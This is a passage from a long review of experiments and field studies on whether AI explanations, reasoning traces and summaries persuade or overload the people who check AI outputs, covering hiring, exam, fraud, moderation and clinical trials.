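An operator can read a trace easily and still accept a wrong answer because the text was convincing. This problem, persuasion, is different from overload, in which the operator can't take in enough of the text to use it. Overload should get worse as the text gets longer and ease when readers have more time. Persuasion should raise acceptance of right and wrong answers alike, and a short text may persuade as well as a long one. If it does, shortening explanations will save busy operators reading time but won't make them less likely to be persuaded by a wrong answer.

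### Private information in a hiring task

Researchers asked 752 people to act as hiring managers to test whether seeing an AI's reasoning makes people neglect facts that they know and the AI doesn't. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education and experience, and an AI recommended whether to hire them. A third of participants saw only the recommendation, a third also saw brief reasoning, and a third also saw extensive reasoning. Participants earned a bonus for good decisions.

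The reasoning came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The full text was too long to use, so the researchers had a language model rewrite it into a brief version with one argument for the decision and an extensive version with three. In one example, the AI recommended rejecting a candidate with little education and average experience. The argument in the brief version, about 60 words long, was that the company had once rejected someone with the same experience and more education. The extensive version, about 180 words long, added two more arguments for rejection.

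The precedent was weaker than it sounded, because in one of the ten past decisions available to the AI, the company had hired someone with the same education as the rejected person and even less experience. The brief text leaves this out, and the extensive text mentions such a hire only to say that the current candidate doesn't fit the profile.

When participants had information that the AI lacked, they agreed with its recommendation 77.3% of the time when it showed no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. The information raised their accuracy by 18.2 percentage points with no reasoning shown, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning. Results for brief and extensive reasoning did not reliably differ.

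The rise of four points means that the reasoning changed about one decision in 25, although the researchers describe it as powerfully persuasive. The smaller gain in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because it compares decisions made with and without the private information. Suppose accuracy is 60% without the information and 78% with it. The gain falls by three points if reasoning only raises the first figure to 63%, so that nobody decides worse, or if it only lowers the second to 75%, so that people make more mistakes. The gain alone doesn't show which of these happened, and an employer would care about the final accuracy.

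The experiment also did not measure the time and effort that reading takes. The text appeared on screen at 20 words a second, and participants had to wait for the AI to finish before they could decide. Those without reasoning watched a loading animation for as long as the brief text took to appear, so waiting time can't explain the difference between the no-reasoning and brief-reasoning groups. Unlike the participants, an analyst with a queue can skip the text and move on.

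### Wrong answers to problems people can't solve

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested raw reasoning traces on high-school graduates. DeepSeek R1 had answered mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants knew the basics but could rarely check an answer by solving the problem themselves. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

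Five groups of 25 people took part. The first saw only the answer. The second also saw the raw trace, the third a summary of the trace, and the fourth a post-hoc explanation arguing that the answer was right. The fifth saw arguments both for and against the answer.

| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Rated the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
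| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Trace summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Arguments for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

With the raw trace, people accepted nearly 15 percentage points more of the right answers than with the answer alone, but about the same share of the wrong ones (the paper's precision and recall figures imply 55% and 53%). If the trace had only made answers more persuasive, people would have accepted more of the wrong ones too.

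Palod and colleagues' own results don't support their claims that traces significantly increased false trust and that only arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People judged 60.4% of answers correctly both with the trace and with the arguments for and against. The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and this was 41.9% with the trace and 47.3% with the answer alone, the highest of the five groups. The one-sided explanation comes closer to the pattern they describe, because acceptance rose for both right and wrong answers. It was also the explanation people most often called helpful.

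The groups were too small for firm conclusions about any of these displays. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the gap between 54.2% and 46.9% is about seven answers. Chance could easily produce that gap, and it could also produce the 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided arguments. The main text reports no significance tests.

Arguments against an answer should still help people who can't solve the problem themselves, because they supply an objection to weigh against a fluent explanation. But people also see objections when the answer is right. At the rates in the table, if 50 of 1,000 outputs were wrong, people shown the raw trace would accept 27 wrong outputs and reject about 238 right ones. With arguments for and against, they would accept three or four fewer wrong outputs and reject about 69 more right ones. Operators who could look things up would reject far fewer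 right outputs in either case, but checking would take time.

People accepted 86.7% of answers when they said the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, and 35.6% when they said it hadn't. They judged 55.8% of answers correctly in the first case and 66.7% in the second. A sense of understanding may make people less careful. The effect could also run the other way, since someone who has already decided that an answer is wrong is unlikely to call the reasoning helpful.

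### Longer explanations and confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length of explanations in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In this part of their research, 179 people each read 40 questions with a language model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 words for short ones. The shortest version was a single sentence of about nine words that gave the answer and the model's confidence.

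People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident with short ones, and least confident with the single sentence. Longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC, for which 50% is chance, was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the single sentence, and the statistical evidence favoured no difference. The models' own confidence, which participants never saw, scored 75% to 78% in separate tests. It therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, which participants did not get from the explanations.

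Overload is an unlikely cause, because even the 115-word explanations take only about half a minute to read. A designer might well consider that short enough for a busy operator. Even one or two sentences of reasons raised confidence above the level for the answer alone, so cutting a trace to one or two sentences wouldn't remove the effect.

In the hiring task, by contrast, the longer text had no reliable advantage over the shorter one. The two results may be compatible, because a probability estimate can rise by a few points without changing a decision to hire or reject. The hiring task also had no version as short as one sentence of reasoning.

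*Explaining Too Much?* compared showing an answer alone, a full trace before the answer, and a summary beside the answer. The 559 participants solved ten reasoning problems in the style of the American law-school admission test. Those who saw summaries performed about as well as those who saw only the answer, but they trusted the AI more and found it more appealing to use. In the earlier experiment by Bhambri and colleagues, readers rated summaries as much less demanding than raw traces. Replacing a raw trace with a summary may make the explanation easier to read but still leave people trusting the AI more than the results justify.

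Steyvers and colleagues found that a few words about certainty strongly affected people's confidence in the model's answers, whatever the length of the explanation. People were least confident when the explanation began "I am not sure", more confident with "somewhat sure" and most confident with "sure". The researchers then simulated a display that matches these words to the model's real confidence, by keeping only the responses in which the two happened to match. With these responses, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely than with ordinary explanations and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

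Nobody has used that display yet, because the researchers selected responses they had already collected. Like any confidence flag, it also wouldn't warn operators about errors the model makes with high confidence.

### Confident wording and missing steps

*Seeing the Reasoning* also found an effect of certainty, in people checking factual claims. Wording that expressed certainty raised their trust, confidence in their decisions and use of the AI's advice, while doubtful wording lowered all three. The way the reasoning appeared, for example after a delay or only on request, made no significant difference.

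In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues tested whether people notice errors in the reasoning itself. A model was given pictures and short texts describing everyday moral situations, judged whether the behaviour in each was acceptable, and explained why in steps. The researchers left some explanations sound and planted one type of error in each of the others. Each of the 800 participants saw a single explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

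| Explanation | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| With an invented detail | 66.3% |
| With a contradiction | 69.0% |
| With a missing step or premise | 39.4% |

To notice an omission, the reader has to work out what should have been there, whereas a contradiction or an invented detail is in the text. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have considered a missing step too obvious to need stating, so some missed omissions may not have been failures of attention. But the question told participants to look for an error, and operators who read without that prompt may notice fewer errors.

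Omissions were also the most common error when Park and colleagues examined explanations from six models, although they relied mainly on GPT-5.2 to find the errors. When the same six models checked for the planted errors, they found 30% to 68% of the omissions and 70% to 94% of the contradictions. The wording of the prompt made a large difference. A general prompt found 31% of omissions and one that described the possible types of error found 79%, both with a false alarm rate of 20%. A prompt aimed only at omissions found 90% but raised false alarms on half of the sound explanations. Asking operators what is missing might help them too, but the experiment didn't test this.

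The researchers also changed the tone of the reasoning by adding words such as "perhaps" or "definitely". Participants reported an error in 50.4% of explanations with a hedged tone, 47.0% with a neutral tone and 40.5% with a confident one. These figures average 46%, well below the 58% average for explanations with planted errors, so they must include sound explanations as well. Park and colleagues treat the decline as a fall in error detection, but a confident tone may make people less willing to report any error, including one that isn't there. However, the researchers report that the effect was strongest for omissions, which suggests that people did miss more real errors.

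Tone barely affected how much people agreed with the judgement or said they would trust the AI. This differs from the results for factual questions, perhaps because people already have opinions about moral situations and don't need one from the AI. Steyvers and colleagues also attached the certainty to the answer, whereas this study spread words expressing it through the reasoning.

An organisation that monitored only trust ratings would not have noticed that a confident tone made people less critical, or that some participants missed errors. Participants who missed a planted error rated their trust at 3.12 out of 7, almost the same as those who read sound explanations (3.23), while those who found the error rated theirs at 1.99. Finding an error may have caused participants to lower their ratings, so these figures don't show that agreeing with the AI made people careless.

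### Sources and contradictions

Explanations can also give readers something to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight difficult two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI answered half of them correctly. The researchers varied whether its answers included a one-paragraph explanation and whether they included three links to sources.

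| Theta's reply | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Minutes spent when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.89 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 1.05 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.39 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.44 |

People agreed with the bare answer more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants could answer, so many participants would have guessed the wrong answer anyway. The 78.2% figure therefore overstates how much Theta misled them, and comparisons between the rows are more informative.

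Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers, as persuasion would, without significantly changing reading time. They would still look like a success in most workplaces. If Theta were right 95% of the time, the rates in the table imply that overall accuracy would rise from about 65% with the answer alone to 75% with an explanation, but people would catch fewer of Theta's errors.

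Sources had a better effect. They increased agreement with Theta when it was right and reduced it when it was wrong. However, 189 of the 308 people never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. People who opened a source also spent about twice as long on the question. They may simply be more careful, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the links.

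Participants also said the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Worse sources could reverse the result, since *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they support the answer only weakly. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers back to 76.9%, close to the level for the answer alone.

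Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which is roughly half. People agreed with these three wrong answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations.

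The contradictions occurred naturally and affected only three questions, so other differences between the questions may have contributed. Although the explanation included the population figures, about seven in ten people accepted the wrong answer. Those who noticed the contradiction could do so only because the figures were there. A tidier summary would have omitted them and kept the claim that Brazil is the largest country in South America.

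Breaking an answer into claims is another way to make it checkable. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a display that does this for answers to questions about academic papers and shows the evidence for each claim. In a test with 26 people, it lowered their trust in language models compared with an ordinary display, but it did not clearly change how much they relied on the answers. A test this small could easily miss a modest change. Still, making people warier of an AI evidently doesn't guarantee that they will rely on it less.

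### Shortening treats one problem

Most of these experiments give better evidence about persuasion than about overload, because their explanations took less than a minute to read. The effects on decisions were modest, at around four or five percentage points in cases where people should have been wary of the AI, and appeared with texts as short as 60 words. Palod and colleagues did use raw traces, and people who read them accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw no reasoning. This is somewhat reassuring, but the result comes from 25 readers who each had only eight problems and no queue of other work waiting.

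An organisation whose operators can't keep up with long traces has good reason to shorten them, but it shouldn't expect shorter traces to make operators more sceptical. Shortening could even make flawed reasoning more persuasive, because a summary has to leave things out, and missing steps are the flaw that readers notice least.

The more promising remedies for persuasion change what the explanation contains, but they can take time. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, including sources added about 11 seconds per question when Theta was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong. In the invented shift of 600 cases with 30 errors, that would add about two hours, half of the time the operator had left after the flags and basic decisions. The total would be higher if more people opened the links.

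Some of these changes need not make the text longer. A 30-word summary for the fraud analyst could list the new delivery address, the lack of any explanation for it on file and the fact that the goods are easy to resell. Another 30-word summary could mention the new address, link to the customer's contact history and note that nine years of clean payments count against fraud. The analyst could read either in about eight seconds, but only the second gives her a reason to doubt the block and a record to check.

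## Trials with clinicians, fraud analysts and other professionals

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or people recruited online. Professionals know more about their cases, which should make explanations more useful to them, but they also have established habits and a queue of cases to clear. They already know where to look in a file, so a chart may only point them to something they would have read anyway. Experiments with lay participants could therefore underestimate or overestimate how useful explanations are to professionals.

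Nagendran and Festor (2024) note that few studies have tested explanations on clinicians, and fewer still have observed physicians in realistic settings. Some papers only ask a handful of experts for their opinion, which doesn't show whether a doctor would notice a wrong prediction. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a SHAP-based report increased their trust in a model's prediction. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* reports that five clinicians rated SHAP charts favourably, but warns against taking these ratings as evidence of clinical benefit.

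In an early trial that measured performance, Lundberg and colleagues (2018) asked five anaesthetists to judge, from records of past operations, which patients were at risk of low blood oxygen. The results suggested that a system with a risk score and SHAP explanations could improve on the doctors' own judgement. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues point out in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) that the trial never showed doctors the score without the explanations. The score alone might therefore have produced the whole improvement.

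### The same three fraud analysts, tested twice

Two trials with fraud analysts tested the effects of the score and the explanation separately. Both used payments to a large online retailer, whose model scores each payment from 0 to 1,000. Software approves most payments that score below 500, rejects most above 617 and sends the uncertain ones in between to analysts.

In the first trial, from *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three professional analysts reviewed payments with the transaction data alone, then with the model's score added, and finally with an explanation added too. Each explanation listed the six inputs that had moved the score most, in red or green. Each list came from one of three attribution methods, SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter.

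Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the trial with the same analysts but made some important changes and added two kinds of fake explanation. One listed inputs picked at random, and the other listed irrelevant details such as the last two digits of an IP address.

| Display | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds, 2022 | Fraud caught, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 48.6% |
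| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 49.3% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 38.4% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 40.5% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 38.7% |
| With random inputs | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 38.7% |
| With irrelevant inputs | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 29.9% |

In the first trial, the score seemed to make analysts faster but less accurate, and the explanations seemed to restore most of the lost accuracy. The evidence for both changes in accuracy is weak. The drop (p = 0.08) was significant only because Jesus and colleagues used a lenient threshold. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the recovery as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report no significant difference between any explanation and the score alone.

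The first trial also used a sample in which half the payments were fraudulent, compared with about 15% of those the analysts normally review. An analyst used to the lower rate will approve most payments, so a habit that is sensible in normal work looks like poor judgement in the trial.

Amarasinghe and colleagues restored the real fraud rate, showed 500 payments with each display and let analysts escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. They also replaced accuracy as the main measure. When 15% of payments are fraudulent, an analyst who approves everything is right 85% of the time, which beats every display in the table. Their measure is the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would earn:

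loss = (0.8 × wrongly blocked payments + 3 × missed fraud) / (4 × all legitimate payments)

Each term is the total value of those payments. A legitimate payment has a weight of four because the retailer earns the sale and, on average, future sales worth three times as much. Blocking it has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the future ones, so the weight for blocking is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8. The weight of three for missed fraud covers the refund and longer-term harm, such as attracting more fraudsters. The researchers estimated some of these weights with the analysts' help.

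If 15 of 100 payments of €100 each are fraudulent, approving all of them loses €4,500 out of a possible €34,000, or 13.2%. At the error rates analysts had with the score alone, they would block about ten honest customers, miss seven or eight frauds and lose about 9%. The actual loss in the trial was 8.9% with the score alone and 9.7% with SHAP. None of the explanations made a significant difference to the loss.

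The score cut the average time per payment from 79 seconds with the data alone to 51, and adding SHAP raised it to 67. These averages include a ten-minute penalty for each escalated payment. Without the penalty, they would be roughly 44 seconds with the data alone, 38 with the score and 48 with SHAP. Most of the time saved by the score therefore came from fewer escalations, while SHAP added about ten seconds of the analyst's own time per payment. In the queueing example with 50 cases an hour, an extra nine seconds made the delay almost five times as long.

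Analysts felt better informed with the real explanations. They said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone, 27% with SHAP and 36% with LIME. They rated the information in the fake explanations much lower, but their decisions were about as good with fake explanations as with real ones.

More worryingly, the last column of the table shows that analysts caught less fraud with every kind of explanation, including the fakes, than with the score alone. But only about 75 of the 500 payments for each display were fraudulent, so the drop from 49% to 38% with SHAP is about eight payments. By a rough calculation, the true effect could be anything from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of five. The displays also came in a fixed order, with the score before the explanations and the fakes last, so the drop may only reflect analysts approving more payments as the trial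 went on.

In interviews afterwards, one analyst said that ignoring explanations that made no sense made the work much faster. Another carefully double-checked them, which may account for some of the extra time. The analysts wanted explanations they could easily verify against other parts of the data. One found the trial much less stressful than real work because there were fewer payments to review in the time available.

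Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that seemingly small design choices can reverse a trial's result. This is plausible, but they changed the fraud rate, the options and the sample size together, and the analysts had already done one such trial, so nobody knows which change mattered most. Neither trial found that explanations significantly improved decisions beyond what the score alone achieved, at least for the uncertain payments that reach analysts.

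### Pointing moderators to the evidence

Social media moderators have even less time per case. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations with 25 experienced Snapchat moderators, who took about 18 seconds per post. Each judged 2,400 posts: 800 without an explanation, 800 with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and 800 with labels on the relevant words.

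For a post that calls immigrants parasites, the general explanation would be a long sentence from the policy about dehumanising comparisons with insects. The labelled version would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. It is shorter than the policy rule, but it shows the moderator where to look.

The policy rule made no difference to speed. The labels saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, after allowing for the length of the posts. In a 420-minute shift, a moderator could judge about 1,500 posts instead of 1,390. Nine of the 25 moderators became significantly faster with the labels, 13 did not clearly change and three became slower. All three had started the experiment with the labels, so they may still have been getting used to unfamiliar posts.

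Most moderators (80%) said they looked at the policy rule only when in doubt, and another 12% ignored it, while 60% used the labels consistently. People who know a policy by heart gain little from rereading it, as the redundancy principle would predict.

This trial also tested whether people would follow wrong explanations. One post in ten broke no rule, and another one in ten broke a rule but came with the wrong explanation. Neither type of explanation significantly changed accuracy, even when Calabrese and colleagues looked only at these posts. The 25 moderators made about 2,000 decisions on harmless posts with each display, far more than the number of fraudulent payments in the analysts' trial. The main weakness of the accuracy results is that the answer key came from crowdworkers, who know the rules less well than the moderators do.

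Moderators may save less time with a real model. People wrote the explanations, and 80% of them were correct. The best model available at the time scored about 53% on a standard measure that combines missed and false labels. With so many wrong labels, moderators might spend the saved time checking them, or might stop looking at them.

### Clinicians and the form of the explanation

Medical trials have focused more on the form and depth of explanations. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 22 general practitioners diagnose lung conditions with a chatbot's help. The doctors had up to 90 seconds to read each case. They then saw the AI's diagnosis with one of four explanations and chose between three answers. Each doctor diagnosed 40 patients, half of them with a version of the AI that made more mistakes.

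| Format | Wrong diagnoses out of 220 | Seconds per case | Workload (NASA-TLX) | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6 | 93.0 | 6.87 | 4.05 |
| Flowchart | 10 | 105.7 | 8.35 | 3.53 |
| Table | 7 | 88.2 | 7.34 | 3.02 |
| Highlighted text | 8 | 91.7 | 7.92 | 4.17 |

The format affected time, workload and trust. Decision trees were the least demanding and flowcharts the most. Doctors trusted highlighted text most, although Chu and colleagues had predicted they would trust it least, and eight of the 22 chose it as their favourite. Several doctors said they liked it because it was familiar or kept the whole clinical picture in view, though it had the second-highest workload.

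The accuracy figures can't show which format is safest. Doctors made only 31 mistakes in 880 decisions (the table's counts are calculated from the reported percentages), so the trial could easily have missed even a format that halved the mistakes. Every doctor saw an explanation, so the trial also can't show whether a diagnosis alone would have worked as well. The paper doesn't report accuracy separately for the cases in which the AI was wrong, where overreliance would show up.

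The times are hard to interpret without those figures. Doctors using a decision tree took 79 seconds per case with the more reliable AI and 107 with the less reliable one. Doctors using a table took 85 and 91 seconds, respectively. The branches of the tree may have helped doctors notice that something was wrong and look into it, or a tree with a mistake in it may just be harder to follow.

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) varied the depth of AI explanation. They asked 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians judged ten images without AI, then ten at each of four levels of AI support. The first level showed only the AI's suggestion, and the next three added, in turn, probabilities, a highlight on the suspected tumour, and markings for areas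 of high and low confidence.

Mental demand was 0.04 to 0.18 points lower on a five-point scale at the three more detailed levels than with the suggestion alone, but none of these differences was significant. Stress rose by 0.39 points when the tumour was highlighted (p = 0.015), but not significantly when confidence areas were added. One significant result in six comparisons could easily be chance. Everyone also went through the levels in the same order, so practice may have offset any extra effort from the added detail.

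Some of the paper's conclusions are stronger than its data support. The abstract states that high confidence scores substantially increased trust, but the estimated rise was 0.10 points and not significant. Low scores had a clearer effect, as clinicians trusted the AI less, agreed with it less and took longer to make a diagnosis. The claim that high confidence caused overreliance rests on a fall in accuracy of 1.5 percentage points, which the paper lists as significant (p = 0.020). It lists a larger fall of 8.7 points with low confidence as far from significant (p = 0.675). This mismatch suggests that the paper may have swapped the two p-values. If so, only the fall with low confidence is significant, and it may only mean that images on which the AI has low confidence are also difficult for clinicians.

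### Clinicians who react in opposite ways

People can also react in opposite ways that an average doesn't show. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. They judged 65 images without the model's help, 65 with its estimate, and 65 with its estimate and an explanation. The explanation showed parts of earlier scans that the model had matched to the new one, much as a clinician might compare a fetus to a 30-week one they had seen before.

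The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone and 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate. Adding the explanation reduced it to 14.3, but this further improvement was not significant. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had copied its answers. They normally take measurements instead of judging age by eye, so the task was unfamiliar and they had more reason to defer to the model.

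Clinicians responded very differently to the explanations. One agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing them and 98% afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Some made larger errors with explanations than without. Clinicians who said the explanations were helpful tended to have improved, but neither age nor experience predicted who would improve. With only ten participants, the trial could have missed a weak or moderate relationship.

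Some proposals would adjust explanations to the operator's expertise. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* reports that less expert staff found an AI tool more helpful, even without an explanation, which fits the expertise reversal effect. But if experience doesn't predict whose decisions improve, a hospital that wants to tailor explanations may have to test each clinician with and without them, or let clinicians choose for themselves.

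Nicolson and colleagues also report that explanations did not slow clinicians down. The average time per image rose 14%, from 17.2 to 19.6 seconds, which was not statistically significant. However, the test treated the two sets of times as if they came from different people, when the same ten clinicians produced both. This makes a real difference harder to detect.

The study defines overreliance differently from most others. Clinicians overrelied if they followed the model when their own estimate was more accurate, and underrelied if they ignored it when the model's was more accurate. With explanations, underreliance was about twice as common as overreliance. When a model is much more accurate than its users, getting them to follow it more often may be a bigger challenge than preventing overreliance.

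*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested how three displays affected clinicians' acceptance of a model's advice: the result alone, the result with SHAP, and the result with SHAP and an explanation in clinical terms. Acceptance was highest with the clinical explanation. One possible reason is that SHAP charts need some introduction. A clinician interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* did not know what a SHAP value was.

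Clinicians who accepted the advice more also tended to report more trust and satisfaction, but accepting advice more often is good only if the advice is right. The richest display added clinical meaning as well as length, so the comparison doesn't show that more detail alone would have the same effect.

### Written advice for people who screen innovations

A field experiment by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues with MIT Solve, an innovation programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, provides evidence that written explanations can persuade professionals. In the experiment, described in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations without AI, with an AI's recommendation alone, or with a recommendation and a written rationale. This is only partly a trial with professionals, because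 72 of the evaluators were experts and 156 were community screeners, according to an earlier paper on the experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024).

Across 3,002 decisions, Lane and colleagues found that the AI's rationales made evaluators rely more on its recommendations instead of strengthening their own judgement. The rationales may also have led evaluators to reject more unconventional ideas with high potential. In an earlier conference paper, Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) reported that the rationales influenced subjective assessments at all levels of expertise.

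Lane and colleagues attribute the result to the high cognitive load of rapid screening. But the three conditions varied the advice evaluators received, not how busy they were, so the experiment can't show that evaluators would have resisted the rationales with more time. In the laboratory, explanations short enough to read in half a minute also raised people's confidence, so persuasion may explain the result better than overload.

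People who screen ideas also may never find out whether a rejected idea would have succeeded, whereas a fraud analyst eventually learns from a disputed charge that a payment was fraudulent. Evaluators who follow a persuasive rationale may therefore never get the feedback that would teach them to question the next one.

### What these trials can't establish

The table compares the six trials with the most detailed results. Unless otherwise noted, times and accuracy show what happened when people saw more explanation.

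| Trial | Sample | Task | Display | Time | Accuracy | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jesus and colleagues | 3 fraud analysts | Approve or decline payments | Score, then three types of attribution | No significant change from score alone | No significant change from score alone | Not reported |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues | The same 3 analysts | Approve, decline or escalate payments | Score, then real or fake attributions | 16 seconds longer with SHAP | No significant change from score alone | Not reported |
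| Calabrese and colleagues | 25 moderators | Judge posts for hate speech | Policy rule or labelled words | 1.34 seconds shorter with labels | No significant change | Not reported |
| Chu and colleagues | 22 general practitioners | Diagnose lung conditions | Four formats, all with an explanation | 88 to 106 seconds, depending on format | 95.5% to 97.3% | Lowest with decision trees |
| Rezaeian and colleagues | 28 clinicians | Classify breast ultrasound images | Four levels of detail | Not reported by level | Not reported by level | Mental demand unchanged; stress higher at one level |
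| Nicolson and colleagues | 10 clinicians | Estimate fetal age | Estimate, then matching scans | No significant change | Error of 15.7 days, then 14.3 | Not reported |

None of the six trials found that an explanation significantly improved accuracy, but most were too small to rule out a useful gain or a serious loss. Giving each person more cases would only partly solve this, because the results also depend on who takes part. The fraud trials collected thousands of decisions from just three analysts, one of whom checked the explanations carefully while another learned to ignore them. A fourth analyst could have changed the average considerably. Nicolson and colleagues found enough variation among ten clinicians to suggest the same problem in medicine.

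The moderation trial gives the best evidence on whether professionals follow wrong explanations, because it included deliberately wrong explanations and separately analysed the posts that had them. Chu and colleagues varied how often the AI was wrong but reported only overall accuracy. Rezaeian and colleagues didn't break accuracy down by level of explanation.

The trials also provide little evidence on how to fit explanations to workload. Only two of the six measured it, and none compared the same professionals on a quiet day and a busy one. The fraud analysts had fewer payments to review than usual, and the doctors saw one case at a time, with no others waiting.

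## Observations of people reviewing alert queues and AI agents

Participants in an experiment usually read the explanation because the researcher has put it on the screen and they have little else to do, but operators at work can leave it unopened, tire halfway through a shift or find a quicker way to clear the queue. Researchers learn about this by interviewing operators, watching them or going through their work records. These methods are much weaker than experiments at establishing causes, because operators who open more explanations may already be more careful.

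### Alert queues that people stop reading

Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, collects public-health data such as case counts and hospital admissions. Its three reviewers monitor up to five million data points a day for outbreaks and reporting errors. The group first tried software that raised an alert when a figure differed too much from its recent values, but it produced tens of thousands of alerts a day (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025, *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System*). At ten seconds each, 20,000 alerts would take one person more than 55 hours.

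The reviewers abandoned the alerts and searched the charts by hand, guided by intuition and what they had heard on the news. They found one or two events per session but missed important ones, especially in small regions and in indicators that the screen didn't show first. They also grew tired of choosing filters and clicking down to the raw figures. Some users of Delphi's data had wanted every region checked systematically, but with manual searching, a region's chance of being checked depended partly on whether it was in the news.

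Delphi also tried combining alerts into batches, but this hid important data because nobody could tell in advance which groupings would be meaningful. Besides the volume of alerts, reviewers had to deal with dull ones. They couldn't tell whether these meant a calm day or badly set thresholds, so they had little reason to keep going.

The group replaced the alerts with a list that ranks data by how far it departs from expectations. Reviewers start at the top and stop when the remaining rows don't seem worth reviewing. Each row has a map and a chart that can show neighbouring regions. Delphi later added filters, overview maps and a history of each score. Reviewers then recorded up to 49 events in a session, and 54 times as many events per minute as before.

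Joshi and colleagues present this as a gain over alerts, but their baseline was the manual searching that had replaced the alerts. The figure counts only the events reviewers recorded, and without a complete list of real events, nobody knows how many they missed. The researchers were also evaluating their own system, and the three reviewers gained practice during the three-month test. Even so, reviewers generally spent more time on each row as Delphi added context, while recording far more events overall than they had by hand. The ranking probably saved them so much searching that they had time to study the rows they opened.

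Security analysts also learn to skip alerts. Conklin and colleagues cite research by Alahmadi and colleagues (2022) in which analysts learned to ignore whole classes of alert that harmless local activity explained. For example, a nightly backup might trigger the same warning 300 times a year. An analyst who closes it unread saves time and is right 300 times, but will also close the warning if an intruder triggers it. Shortening the explanation inside the alert doesn't help an analyst who never opens it. (It is uncertain how many alerts analysts typically face, because the counts Conklin and colleagues cite come from Vectra AI, a company that sells security software.)

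Conklin and colleagues also cite a long-running study by Singh and colleagues (2025) of analysts who used language models in a live security centre. Singh and colleagues found that the analysts used the models to understand cases and gather context, and made the final decisions themselves. The researchers advised designers to show analysts evidence instead of recommendations.

### Who opens an optional SHAP chart

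In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, Shia, Peng and colleagues (2026) followed 156 nurses at a hospital in Taiwan for six months after the hospital introduced scheduling software. A model predicted how much work each nurse could take on, and nurses could choose to view SHAP values showing which factors, such as recent overtime, had moved the prediction. After an hour of training, 82 nurses (53%) viewed these explanations at least once per scheduling cycle, which was about a month.

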